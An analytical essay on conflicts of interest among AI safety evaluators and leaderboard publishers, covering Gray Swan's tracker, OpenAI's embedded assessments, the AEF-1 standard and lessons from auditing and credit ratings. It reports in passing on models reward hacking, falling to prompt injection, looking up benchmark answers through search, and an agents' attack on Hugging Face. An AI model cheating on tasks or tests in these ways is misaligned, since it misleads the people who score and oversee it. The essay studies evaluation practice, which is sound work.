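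Even a scorer that is independent in every other way can mislead readers if developers can veto its reports. Every published report may be accurate, but the bad results will be missing. A scorer also needs to be free to decline to give a verdict. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists Claude Opus 4.6 among the models Apollo examined, and records that Apollo declined to provide a formal assessment of it. That entry keeps readers from taking Apollo's involvement as an endorsement.

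### Conflicts of interest and bias

A conflict of interest is a tie that gives a scorer a reason to prefer one result over another. Bias is the difference between the result a scorer reports and the result an equally competent scorer without the tie would have reported. A contract or a list of directors is enough to establish a conflict, but establishing bias requires a second result for comparison. Reuel and colleagues found that most published scores have only one source.

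A scorer can bias a ranking without falsifying anything. It makes dozens of small decisions, such as which scenarios to include, how to grade an ambiguous answer and whether to rerun a test after an odd result. If it double-checks only the results that would embarrass a client, it will tilt the ranking. But the number of conflicts of interest a scorer has doesn't determine how scrupulous or careful it is.

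A scorer's conflict of interest should worry readers more when they cannot check the score. If the prompts are private, readers have to rely on the scorer's judgement and honesty, so they need to know who pays it. The scorer's motives hardly matter when the prompts, answers and grading rules are public, because a sceptic can rerun the test.

### Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker

Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, launched on 1 December 2026, covers 17 benchmarks and has reports on 78 models. Gray Swan keeps its test prompts private. According to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the company's own researchers write the benchmarks, run each new release on them and publish every result. Gray Swan also says it funds its public evaluations independently and controls its findings, iAfrica reports. If so, no developer can buy a test on the tracker or suppress a score.

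No developer pays for its place on Gray Swan's tracker, but developers are customers of the company, which presumably pays for the tracker. Gray Swan's sales page, *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, offers developers attacks on their unreleased models, comparisons with competitors' models, findings they can cite in their own documents, and training that makes a model's safety behaviour harder to remove. The Future of Life Institute lists Gray Swan among the outside organisations that tested GPT-5 for OpenAI.

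Gray Swan's customers could have an advantage even if the company scored everyone honestly. Gray Swan runs the Arena, a series of public competitions in which volunteers try to break models for prize money, and it uses their attacks in the tracker's tests. It also offers developers results and attack data from the same competitions. A customer could train its next model on this material to resist the kinds of attack that the tracker will later use. The model would then be more resistant to those attacks, and its better score would be correct. But a developer that did not buy the service would be at a disadvantage, and readers might take its lower rank as a sign that it cares less about safety.

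Gray Swan also shares control of the tests with Nvidia, whose Nemotron models it ranks. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that the two companies introduced 12 of the tracker's 17 tests. The tracker's five "general" risk areas also closely match those in a taxonomy that Nvidia developed with Microsoft and Artificial Analysis.

The closest personal tie is to OpenAI. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and as a director he owes it loyalty. He has also chaired the board's safety committee, which can delay the release of a model. A bad score for an OpenAI model could reflect badly on the committee that let OpenAI release it, so Kolter has a non-financial reason to care about the score.

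Gray Swan has taken some steps to address such concerns. The tracker's website has an independence policy, a way to report errors and a public changelog. The changelog entry for 2 December, the day after the launch, mentions prompt-injection results for "Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Gray Swan Cygnet)". Gray Swan has used the name Cygnet for its own hardened models, so this appears to be Nvidia's model, which had the worst prompt-injection score at launch, with Gray Swan's protection added. If so, Gray Swan now ranks its own product on a test it wrote, next to the model the product is meant to improve.

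Like other security vendors, Gray Swan gains when unprotected models look weak. The label at least tells readers whose product they are looking at.

The same changelog entry mentions a "Meta credit on Reward Hacking" but doesn't explain what Meta did. Reward hacking means cheating to complete a task, for example by exploiting a flaw in how it is scored. If Meta contributed scenarios to the benchmark, it had some control over a test used to score its rivals. The credit is ordinary academic courtesy if Meta only supplied data or an idea.

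### Do the tracker's results follow its ties?

The table below lists some of the tracker's launch results beside each developer's known connection to Gray Swan. The reward hacking figure is the share of runs in which the model cheated, and the prompt injection figure is how often the model was compromised within 15 attacks. Lower is better for both.

| Developer | Known connection to Gray Swan | Reward hacking | Prompt injection |
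|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Kolter's board seat; Gray Swan tested GPT-5 before release | GPT-6.2 Astra 0.8% (lowest) | — |
| Anthropic | Gray Swan tested Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 4.1% | Close behind Google |
| Google | Unknown; Google does not name its outside testers | Gemini 4 Neon 8.0%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8% | Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% (lowest) |
| xAI | Unknown; xAI does not name its outside testers | Grok 4.7 50.9% | — |
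| Nvidia | Helped make 12 of the 17 benchmarks | Among the worst | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% (highest) |

Readers can infer little about whether the scorer is biased from the high scores of the companies in the first two rows. OpenAI has the closest tie to the scorer and the best reward-hacking score, and OpenAI and Anthropic together took the top seven places on that benchmark. But both companies have large safety teams and would probably do well on a fair test too, so a fair scorer and a biased one would both be likely to report these results.

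For example, using invented numbers, suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a scorer favours OpenAI, and that OpenAI would come first 90% of the time with a scorer that favoured it and 50% of the time with a fair one. Seeing OpenAI in first place should raise the reader's suspicion from 10% to about 17%. Suppose the reader also has a 10% suspicion that the scorer favours Nvidia, but thinks Nvidia would come first 50% of the time with a scorer that favoured it and 5% of the time with a fair one. If Nvidia had come first, that suspicion should have risen to about 53%.

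Nvidia, a Gray Swan partner, came last on prompt injection, which is evidence that Gray Swan doesn't favor its partners. That evidence is weaker because Gray Swan also sells a remedy for weak open-weight models, and a low score for Nvidia could help sell it. Google came first on prompt injection, which suggests that Gray Swan doesn't simply favor OpenAI, but nobody outside Google and Gray Swan can tell whether Google is also a customer.

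Small choices about the tests could still have decided the order near the top. The reward-hacking score is an average over 25 scenarios, so replacing one can move a model's score by up to 4 percentage points. GPT-6.2 Astra leads Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 3.3 points, so replacing one scenario could have reversed their order without anyone altering a result. It could not have brought Grok 4.7, which cheated in about half its runs, close to the leaders. Readers can reasonably trust the large gaps on the tracker more than the order of the leading models.

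Gray Swan also ran more tests on some models than on others. In early December its report on GPT-6.2 Astra had 16 results, and its report on Gemini 4 Neon, which came out a day later, had eight. Differences like this may just reflect the time it takes to run tests, or that some tests do not suit some models, but they still affect what a reader learns about each developer.

The Arena competitions provide a partial check on these results, because the volunteers do not know which model they are attacking and so cannot favour or target a particular company. In the November 2026 challenge, which covered 24 models, attacks succeeded least often against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, in 0.3% of attempts, and most often against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, in 11.4%. Gray Swan still set the goals and the rules for counting a success, so the check does not cover the grading.

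Results from another organisation, FAR.AI, agree with the tracker's for some developers. FAR.AI found 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for the Anthropic and OpenAI models, according to its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap in Frontier AI Model* (2026). The tracker's misuse results follow the same order, with 1.4% of attacks seeking help with chemical weapons succeeding against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% against Gemini 4 Neon. But the two organisations tested different models, and FAR.AI's result doesn't cover reward hacking. FAR.AI also has a tie to OpenAI, since the Future of Life Institute lists it, like Gray Swan, among the outside testers of GPT-5.

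The pattern on the tracker therefore neither proves bias nor rules it out. To find out, someone without these ties would have to run the private tests on the same models, which would require Gray Swan's permission.

### When a developer buys into a scorer or a host

Gray Swan already had ties to companies it scores when it published its first table. An established leaderboard can also lose some of its independence if a developer buys a stake in the company that publishes it.

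Meta bought about 49% of Scale AI in June 2025 for about $14 billion and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead Meta's AI work. The stake reportedly carries no voting rights. Scale AI continues to publish safety leaderboards, including the one for *FORTRESS*. The US standards agency, NIST, has described the company as a "third-party evaluator". That description fits when Scale AI scores a model made by a small developer with no link to it, but fits badly when it scores models made by Meta or by Meta's competitors OpenAI and Google.

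The purchase doesn't show that Scale AI has changed a score, and non-voting shares would give Meta no direct way to order a change. The risks are more indirect, because Meta's profits now affect the value of Scale AI's business, and Meta's AI chief used to run Scale AI, which holds the private half of the FORTRESS prompts. Comparing scores on the two halves would give readers some protection. If Meta's models did better on the private half than on the public half, by a much wider margin than other developers' models did, that would be a reason for suspicion. Scale AI could make this check easy by publishing separate scores for the two halves.

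Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face raises a different problem, because Hugging Face mostly hosts other people's tests rather than grading models itself. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that Nvidia had confirmed it was buying the company for $12.93 billion and had promised to leave it open. A host can decide what to display prominently, what to remove and whom to let in. As part of Nvidia, Hugging Face would also largely decide which closed models, including competitors of Nvidia's Nemotron, appear on its own safety leaderboards.

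NIST describes an experiment in which Scale AI caught models using search tools to look up the answers to benchmark questions. When Scale AI blocked their access to Hugging Face, which hosted many of the benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%. Any special advantage for Nvidia would come from what users keep private on the site, such as restricted datasets or unreleased models, since the public answers are open to everyone. Publishers who keep test items there now have a reason to ask whether Nvidia's model builders could see them.

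### Who controls publication when a developer grants early access

An owner can influence a scorer from within, but a developer can also influence a scorer it does not own by offering access to models before release in exchange for a say over what the scorer publishes. Scorers can avoid this trade by testing only released models through their own accounts, but then they cannot find a problem before the public is exposed to it.

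The Future of Life Institute asked developers about these terms in 2025. The table below shows what it recorded from company surveys and published documents for its second index that year.

| Developer | Who could publish what outside testers found? | Other terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The testers, after company review and possible redaction; Anthropic also published its own summary | Testers' data not stored |
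| OpenAI | The testers, freely for their own tests of the released model, but only with approval for anything from the early-access period | OpenAI had the final say on what went into its system card |
| Google DeepMind | Its own staff rated the outputs and wrote the reports | Testers paid but not named |
| xAI | The testers, after company review and possible redaction | Testers not named |
| Z.ai | The testers, without company approval, once the model was out | Its named tester answers to a Chinese ministry |
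| Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba | No information | No information |

On paper, Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave its testers the most freedom, but the tester it named was the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which is subordinate to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The academy may still need the government's permission to publish, even if it doesn't need Z.ai's. Google DeepMind let testers choose their own methods, but its own experts then decided how serious the findings were.

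In November 2025 OpenAI published extracts from its contracts with assessors, which show how broad a right of approval can be. An assessor had to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything. The contracts also defined the outputs of unreleased models as OpenAI's confidential information, including work the assessor had created with those models. OpenAI says it uses its right of approval to check facts and protect secrets, but the extracts do not limit it to those purposes, so OpenAI could also refuse to approve a finding it didn't like.

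In an article on its assessment of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, METR (2025) describes one such review. It says it kept all its conclusions but made one material edit at OpenAI's request. METR had recommended that OpenAI set out clear criteria for its risk thresholds. To discuss OpenAI's response, METR compared a published paper with an earlier draft. OpenAI asked METR to remove the comparison because the company treats drafts as confidential. That rule is normal, but the edit removed evidence about whether OpenAI had acted on an outsider's advice, and readers know about the edit only because METR disclosed it.

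METR later negotiated better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, under which the participating companies could no longer veto its conclusions. It sent them a draft a week before publication as notice, not for approval. Any company could have withdrawn partway through, and each could still redact or anonymise non-public information about itself, which gave the companies some control over the evidence readers could use to judge the conclusions. METR flagged redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions, and it acknowledges that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

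### OpenAI's embedded assessments of November 2026

On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, as Anthropic had already promised to do. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), he said that evaluators would have "employee-like access" to internal systems. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (another nonprofit evaluator) and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that assessors would get some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needed.

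The assessors are among the best-known outside evaluators, though they do not produce leaderboard scores. The terms they accepted show what a large developer will currently agree to.

Apollo published the most detailed terms, which the newsletter thezvi quotes at length. A team of six will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information from them, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions. OpenAI cannot request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. This improves on the 2025 contracts because readers will at least be able to tell that something is missing and roughly how much it matters.

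The rules on conversations are tighter. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Apollo must also involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee OpenAI has not approved in advance. Employees are therefore unlikely to bring safety complaints to Apollo in confidence. The Geek's Russian-language article *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж* reports that OpenAI can also restrict access for security or technical reasons or to protect its intellectual property.

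The other three agreements vary a good deal:

- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is narrower than METR proposed.
- Transluce will spend six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. It cannot tell the public its results for models that OpenAI uses only internally.
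- Goodfire will help to monitor and debug training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish some findings.

Goodfire's role looks more like a contractor's than an auditor's. The newsletter also cites a report that OpenAI, its client, had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but a company is in an unusual position to criticise a client that has considered buying it.

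Critics focused on the limits of the assessors' access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none had access to Slack, which OpenAI's staff use to exchange messages. She said interviews help outsiders find their blind spots. Another objection is that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, arguably the first thing an auditor should check.

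OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. This is a fair defence of a pilot scheme that nobody required OpenAI to run in this form, but it does not explain why Altman promised more in September.

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also objected. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated its agents' attack on Hugging Face. He wrote that embedded auditing works only if auditors get the same access as an employee, "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". The three have their own conflict of interest, as former employees in a dispute with the company, but they know better than most people what an auditor would need to see. The stated reason for firing them was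 that they had improperly shared information during an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not OpenAI was right to fire them, their colleagues now have a reason to be careful about what they tell an assessor.

### Bak-Coleman's case against the evaluators

The critics of OpenAI's scheme mostly took the evaluators' own independence for granted. Twelve days later, the social scientist Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) questioned it in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, which responds to an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum. The forum is a group of 12 research organisations that includes METR and Transluce. Its letter calls on AI companies to rely on "meaningfully independent" evaluators, and Bak-Coleman argues that many of the forum's members are not.

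According to Bak-Coleman, wealthy people invest in AI companies and also fund charities, which then fund evaluators, and staff move between all three. Many of the charities are linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has put a great deal of money into AI safety. His main example is Page Hedley, who runs an evaluator called Guidelight. Hedley previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, worked at a research centre with effective-altruist funding, ran an AI programme for an effective-altruist philanthropy, and co-founded a forecasting institute with similar funding. Bak-Coleman also points out that a METR board member was once a founding adviser to Transluce.

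Bak-Coleman is most effective when he applies the test in METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who read the full details of a conflict would have "materially less trust" in the assessment. He asks how the public would feel if the companies were BP and Shell, and a charity funded by oil investors stood between them and their inspectors. Few people would consider such inspectors independent. He expects evaluators to reply that some donors have given their shares to charity and some former employees have sold theirs, but he says the issue is the structure and how it looks, not anyone's personal integrity.

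Bak-Coleman makes a strong case about conflicts of interest but an incomplete one about bias. He describes his map of the connections as far from exhaustive and allows for exceptions such as the Center for Democracy and Technology. He does not compare the findings of well-connected evaluators with those of others. It is also unclear which way a bias would go. A donor with shares in one AI company would benefit from reassuring findings about that company and alarming ones about its rivals, while a donor who thinks that AI could destroy humanity might prefer alarming findings about all of them. The oil comparison omits this second motive, since few oil investors believe that oil companies will destroy humanity. That motive would still be a reason for the public to want evaluators with other sources of money.

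The evaluators' best reply is that their expertise and access come from the same circles as their staff and money. Few people know how to test an advanced model for deception, and many of them learned by working at a developer or at an organisation that effective altruists funded. OpenAI has made a similar argument about its gpt-oss models. It asked outsiders to review its worst-case experiments rather than repeat them, because the work needed infrastructure and skills "not commonly available outside of major AI labs". This argument is probably true, although OpenAI benefits from it by keeping control of the experiments. An evaluator that hired nobody from these circles might be independent but unable to spot a badly designed test.

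Another defence of today's evaluators comes from a commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, who argued that legislators will find it easier to require evaluations if capable evaluators already exist, because the law would only have to make a voluntary practice mandatory. That is a good reason to build up the evaluators now, but it does not make their current reports more independent.

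The reply about expertise also answers only part of Bak-Coleman's complaint. The need for expertise explains why evaluators hire former employees of AI companies, but not why they need donors who hold shares in those companies. A skilled tester can do the same work with a government grant or money from a levy on all developers. A law could also give evaluators a right to access, so that they don't depend on a developer's goodwill.

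## Rules meant to keep scorers independent, and whether such rules work

Evaluators have already written rules for themselves. The most detailed are in AEF-1, a standard of about 19 pages titled *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. The AI Evaluator Forum, whose open letter Bak-Coleman criticised, published it on 4 December 2025. The standard includes a checklist that evaluators can fill in and publish with their results to show readers which conditions the evaluation met.

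Some of the people who wrote AEF-1 work for organisations that follow it. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) names Conrad Stosz, Charles Foster and Samira Nedungadi among the writers of AEF-1. They work respectively at Transluce, METR and SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological risks, and the Forum lists all three organisations as early adopters. Transluce also founded and chairs the Forum, according to its *Governance* page. Many professions began by regulating themselves, and evaluators know better than outsiders how developers put pressure on them, but this arrangement means that the early adopters helped to set the rules they follow.

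### Control, pay, access and publication

Section 2.2 of AEF-1 requires the evaluator to be able to state that the company whose system it tested "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". That rules out a subsidiary, but it is debatable whether Meta's large minority stake in Scale AI amounts to financial control when Scale AI scores a Meta model.

Section 2.4 covers ties that fall short of control. The evaluator must have "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". Item 3 covers equity stakes, including stakes that a competitor of the tested company holds in the evaluator. Item 5 covers staff on the evaluation who also work for the tested company or a direct competitor. An evaluator with several conflicts of interest could therefore meet this section by disclosing them.

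The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), gives the Forum's position on pay, access and publication, and cites AEF-1 as an example of the terms the Forum wants codified. The letter concerns evaluators who work inside a company, though most of its conditions would also make sense for a leaderboard publisher. Apollo Research published its own rules, *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), a week before AEF-1 came out. The table compares the two. A dash means that Apollo's published norms have no rule on the subject.

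| Subject | The Forum's rule | Apollo's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | No reward that depends on the findings; no other significant business with frontier AI companies (letter) | No pay that depends on the outcome; otherwise it generally asks for a fair market fee |
| Ownership | No control by the tested company (AEF-1); no ownership or governance by frontier AI companies (letter) | No separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate |
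| Employment | Disclose staff who also work for the tested company or a direct competitor (AEF-1) | Anyone with a financial interest in the tested organisation stays out of the evaluation |
| Access | The same as the company's own highly privileged employees (letter) | — |
| Publication | Evaluator keeps full editorial control; companies may redact only for listed reasons and for a limited time (letter) | No work that would misrepresent its results |
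| Disclosure | Disclose conflicts of interest (AEF-1); also the terms and the access (letter) | — |

Apollo's rule on staff is stricter than AEF-1's in one respect, because it removes the person with the conflict instead of telling readers about the conflict. Apollo's rule on investments has become more important now that the company is becoming a for-profit business with shares to sell. The rule would stop a developer that Apollo evaluates from investing in Apollo, but not an investment fund that owns a large part of that developer.

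Apollo and METR disagree about how evaluators should be paid. Apollo argues that they should charge a proper fee, as larger and older industries do, until a better mechanism exists. METR takes donations instead. Both policies give someone influence over the evaluator, because it depends on either its clients or its donors for money.

The letter's rule on other business would be awkward for some leaderboard publishers. Gray Swan, for example, sells to developers that it ranks, and those sales look like significant business. The chief executives of Artificial Analysis and FAR.AI both signed the letter in a personal capacity. Signing did not commit them to running their own leaderboards by its rules, but a reader could fairly ask them to do so.

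OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 were an early test of how much the letter could achieve. Transluce's chief executive and a member of METR's policy staff had signed it in September, but both organisations then accepted limits on their work that left them with less than the letter's stated minimum. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a "lopsided power dynamic" between developers and evaluators. An evaluator that insists on the full conditions may get no access, and then the public learns nothing from it. I would not call accepting less a betrayal, but if evaluators will waive the minimum, it is only a starting point for negotiation.

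The rule on publication also allows more secrecy than it first appears to. In November 2026 METR published an assessment of how fast Anthropic was improving its models, based on about 11 weeks of internal data and on interviews with staff. METR concluded that the pace had roughly doubled in a year, but NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that Anthropic's redactions limited how detailed METR's estimates could be. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that METR had complete independence to reach its own conclusions. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. The Forum's letter allows redactions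 to protect intellectual property and public safety, so Anthropic could probably have cut much the same material under those rules, at least for a time.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that the developer and evaluator agree on access to systems, information and staff before a review begins, because the developer may otherwise restrict access once the evaluator starts following up a worrying finding. It also warns against giving the developer too much control over the evaluator's notes and records.

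### Bak-Coleman's objections to AEF-1

After Bak-Coleman's first essay, people involved in the Forum pointed him to AEF-1 as evidence that they took independence seriously, but he was not persuaded. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, published on 3 December, Bak-Coleman (2026) imagines a man who co-founds an AI company with his sister, gives her his shares, and leaves to start an evaluation organisation. Their father has invested in the company, and his charity funds the evaluator. While the man is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary. Bak-Coleman says no specific question in AEF-1's checklist would catch any of these conflicts.

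Bak-Coleman's objection about employment is the most convincing. The checklist item on jobs covers only people who work for the developer at the time of the evaluation, so someone who left last month, has just finished a consulting contract or is considering an offer can truthfully answer "no". The scientific journal *PNAS* treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Bak-Coleman gives three cases. One of METR's evaluators was in talks about a job at Anthropic during the November assessment, a former OpenAI employee worked on METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, and a researcher who had consulted for OpenAI later co-wrote a Transluce report that covered GPT-4o.

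AEF-1's general duty to disclose potential conflicts is broad enough to cover a job offer, and METR seems to have applied it that way, since Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is the disclosure section of METR's own report. But the checklist for the *Frontier Risk Report* does not mention the recent departure from OpenAI. People filling in a form tend to answer the questions on it, so adding a question about employment in the past few years and pending job offers would be an easy improvement.

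Research on credit rating agencies, which grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to default, suggests that the prospect of a job with a rated company affects an analyst's judgement. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving Doors on Wall Street*, studied analysts who left an agency to work for a company they had rated. They compared these analysts' ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same companies, and found that the analysts had rated their future employers too generously. The analysts did not inflate their ratings of other companies. Kempf (2020), in *The Job Rating Game*, found that among analysts who rated complex securities, investment banks were more likely to hire the accurate ones. The prospect of a job can therefore reward good work if the employer is looking for skill. Readers of an AI evaluation cannot tell whether the developer hires evaluators for skill or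 for generous scores, which is a reason to exclude anyone who is a candidate for a job there from the evaluation.

Bak-Coleman also objects that section 2.2 bars control by the tested company but not by its competitors. Under that section, OpenAI could control an evaluator that assesses Anthropic. He points out that Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025 and that Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. If Anthropic still has the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not stop the assessment. He acknowledges that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. The Forum's letter is stricter than AEF-1, because it says that frontier AI companies in general should not own or govern an evaluator. Copying that wording into section 2.2 would close most of the gap. The gap is especially serious for a leaderboard, because a company can move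 ahead of a rival by lowering the rival's score as well as by raising its own.

AEF-1 addresses direct equity held by a spouse, an equivalent partner or a dependant. That group excludes the sister in Bak-Coleman's example, as well as parents, close friends and former colleagues. Any such rule needs a limit, because a small field in which most people know each other could not function if every friendship counted. But a sibling with a founder's stake in the company is a clear conflict of interest, and the general duty to disclose would cover it only if the evaluator thought to mention it.

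The objection about future access is different because better drafting would not solve it. Every evaluator that needs a developer's permission has a reason to avoid offending that developer, so disclosing this would add nothing. The Forum's letter calls for protection against retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding, but a developer can choose another evaluator next time without giving a reason. Publishers that test released models through ordinary accounts have much less to fear from developers, which is an underrated advantage of leaderboards over embedded assessments.

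Bak-Coleman's last objection is that an evaluator's donors can own undisclosed stakes in AI companies. A list of donors does not help readers much if they do not know what the donors own. The evaluator might not know either, and a donor might refuse to say. A donor with a diversified fortune and small holdings in large companies probably gains very little from one favourable report, but an early investor whose wealth is mostly in one developer could gain much more. An evaluator could ask each major donor whether it has a stake above some threshold, and publish the answer or the refusal.

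He also complains that AEF-1 ignores the large literature on conflicts of interest in other fields. Nearly all of AEF-1's 39 references concern AI, and about a third cite its authors' own work. The medical journal editors' policy, which he prefers, is about a page long. A short rule with a wide definition and a look-back period would probably catch more conflicts than a long list of specific questions.

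### Audit Cards and the limits of disclosure

Even imperfect disclosure would improve on what evaluators used to provide. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard format for describing the circumstances of an evaluation. An audit card has six parts: who the auditors are, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how the company chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. In each part, auditors should also justify their choices and state their assumptions and the limits of their findings.

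The researchers then scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on how fully they covered each part, from 0 for no coverage to 2 for full coverage. Descriptions of what the evaluators had tested averaged 1.25. Descriptions of access averaged 0.35, and those of how companies chose and paid the auditors averaged 0.15. Only three reports scored above 0 on how auditors were chosen and paid, and all three came from developers describing their own models. The seven reports from Apollo, METR and the UK's AI Security Institute all scored 0 on that item.

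These scores measure only what the reports disclosed, so they do not show that the seven evaluations were compromised. They also predate AEF-1, and METR's later reports disclose far more. But the scores do show that outside evaluators left out the facts readers most need to judge their independence. The report with the highest average, 1.44, was Google's own paper on Gemini 1.5, so an evaluation can be well documented without being independent.

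A leaderboard could publish an audit card for the whole table. Gray Swan would have to state on its card which of the ranked developers are its customers, so readers would no longer have to guess whether Google and xAI are among them. Gray Swan would lose little by this, except perhaps the goodwill of customers who prefer not to be named.

However, disclosure tells readers that a scorer has a reason to skew its results without removing that reason. Readers then have to decide how much to discount the score, usually with no idea of the right amount.

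### What happened when a regulator changed who chose and paid the auditors

The best evidence on removing a scorer's reason to favour the party being scored comes from factories in India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial in Gujarat, a state that required certain industrial plants to have an environmental audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported too much pollution could expect to lose the client.

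Working with the state's pollution regulator, the researchers divided 473 plants at random. The old system continued for 240 of them. For the other 233, the researchers made several changes at once:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

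Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust in chimney smoke. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. Plants cut their pollution in response, by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the plants that had polluted most.

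Some auditors worked under both systems in the same period. They reported truthfully at the plants under the new rules and kept understating pollution at the others. This suggests that the auditors already knew how to measure pollution, and that the improvement did not come from choosing more honest people.

The trial tested the changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. An AI evaluator that adopted only the fixed fee, for example, might not get the same result.

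### What studies of credit ratings add

Nobody has run a comparable trial on credit rating agencies, but a change in who paid them allows a comparison. Investors used to pay for ratings. In 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds instead, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of about 800 bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave higher ratings than S&P to the same bonds. Once S&P charged issuers too, the difference disappeared because S&P gave higher ratings than before, mainly where it could expect larger fees or where the borrower was weaker.

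Comparing ratings of the same bonds rules out the most obvious alternative explanation, that the two agencies were rating different borrowers. But this was not a randomised experiment, and something else might have changed at S&P in 1974.

A scorer can also distort a result after running a sound test. Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, examined 916 collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which are bundles of loans divided into safer and riskier slices. They found that a leading rating agency often adjusted its model's output in the issuer's favour, and that the CDOs with the largest adjustments later suffered the worst downgrades. Before April 2007, about 91% of CDOs with the top AAA rating met only the agency's own standard for the next grade down. The publisher of a safety leaderboard can make similar adjustments when it sets weights, excludes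 faulty prompts or chooses settings. Publishing the unadjusted scores as well would let readers see how much those decisions changed the results.

Adding more scorers does not necessarily make scores more reliable. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) found that as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share, the two established agencies gave higher ratings that predicted defaults less well. An issuer with more agencies to choose from can put more pressure on each of them. But Xia (2014) found that S&P's ratings became more informative after an agency paid by investors began to cover the same companies. Both results make sense if the source of the money matters more than the number of agencies. By that reasoning, a buyer should want at least one leaderboard whose publisher earns nothing from developers, and should not be much reassured by three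 whose publishers all sell to developers.

### Stronger designs for AI evaluation

Pooled funding is the Gujarat change that AI companies could adopt most easily. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, so that no evaluator depends on one developer's fee. It suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body the developers set up, start the fund. That would be quick, but the companies could still cut off funding to an evaluator they all disliked. A fund would protect evaluators better if people outside the industry decided how to spend the money and each company had to pay even if it disliked the previous year's reports.

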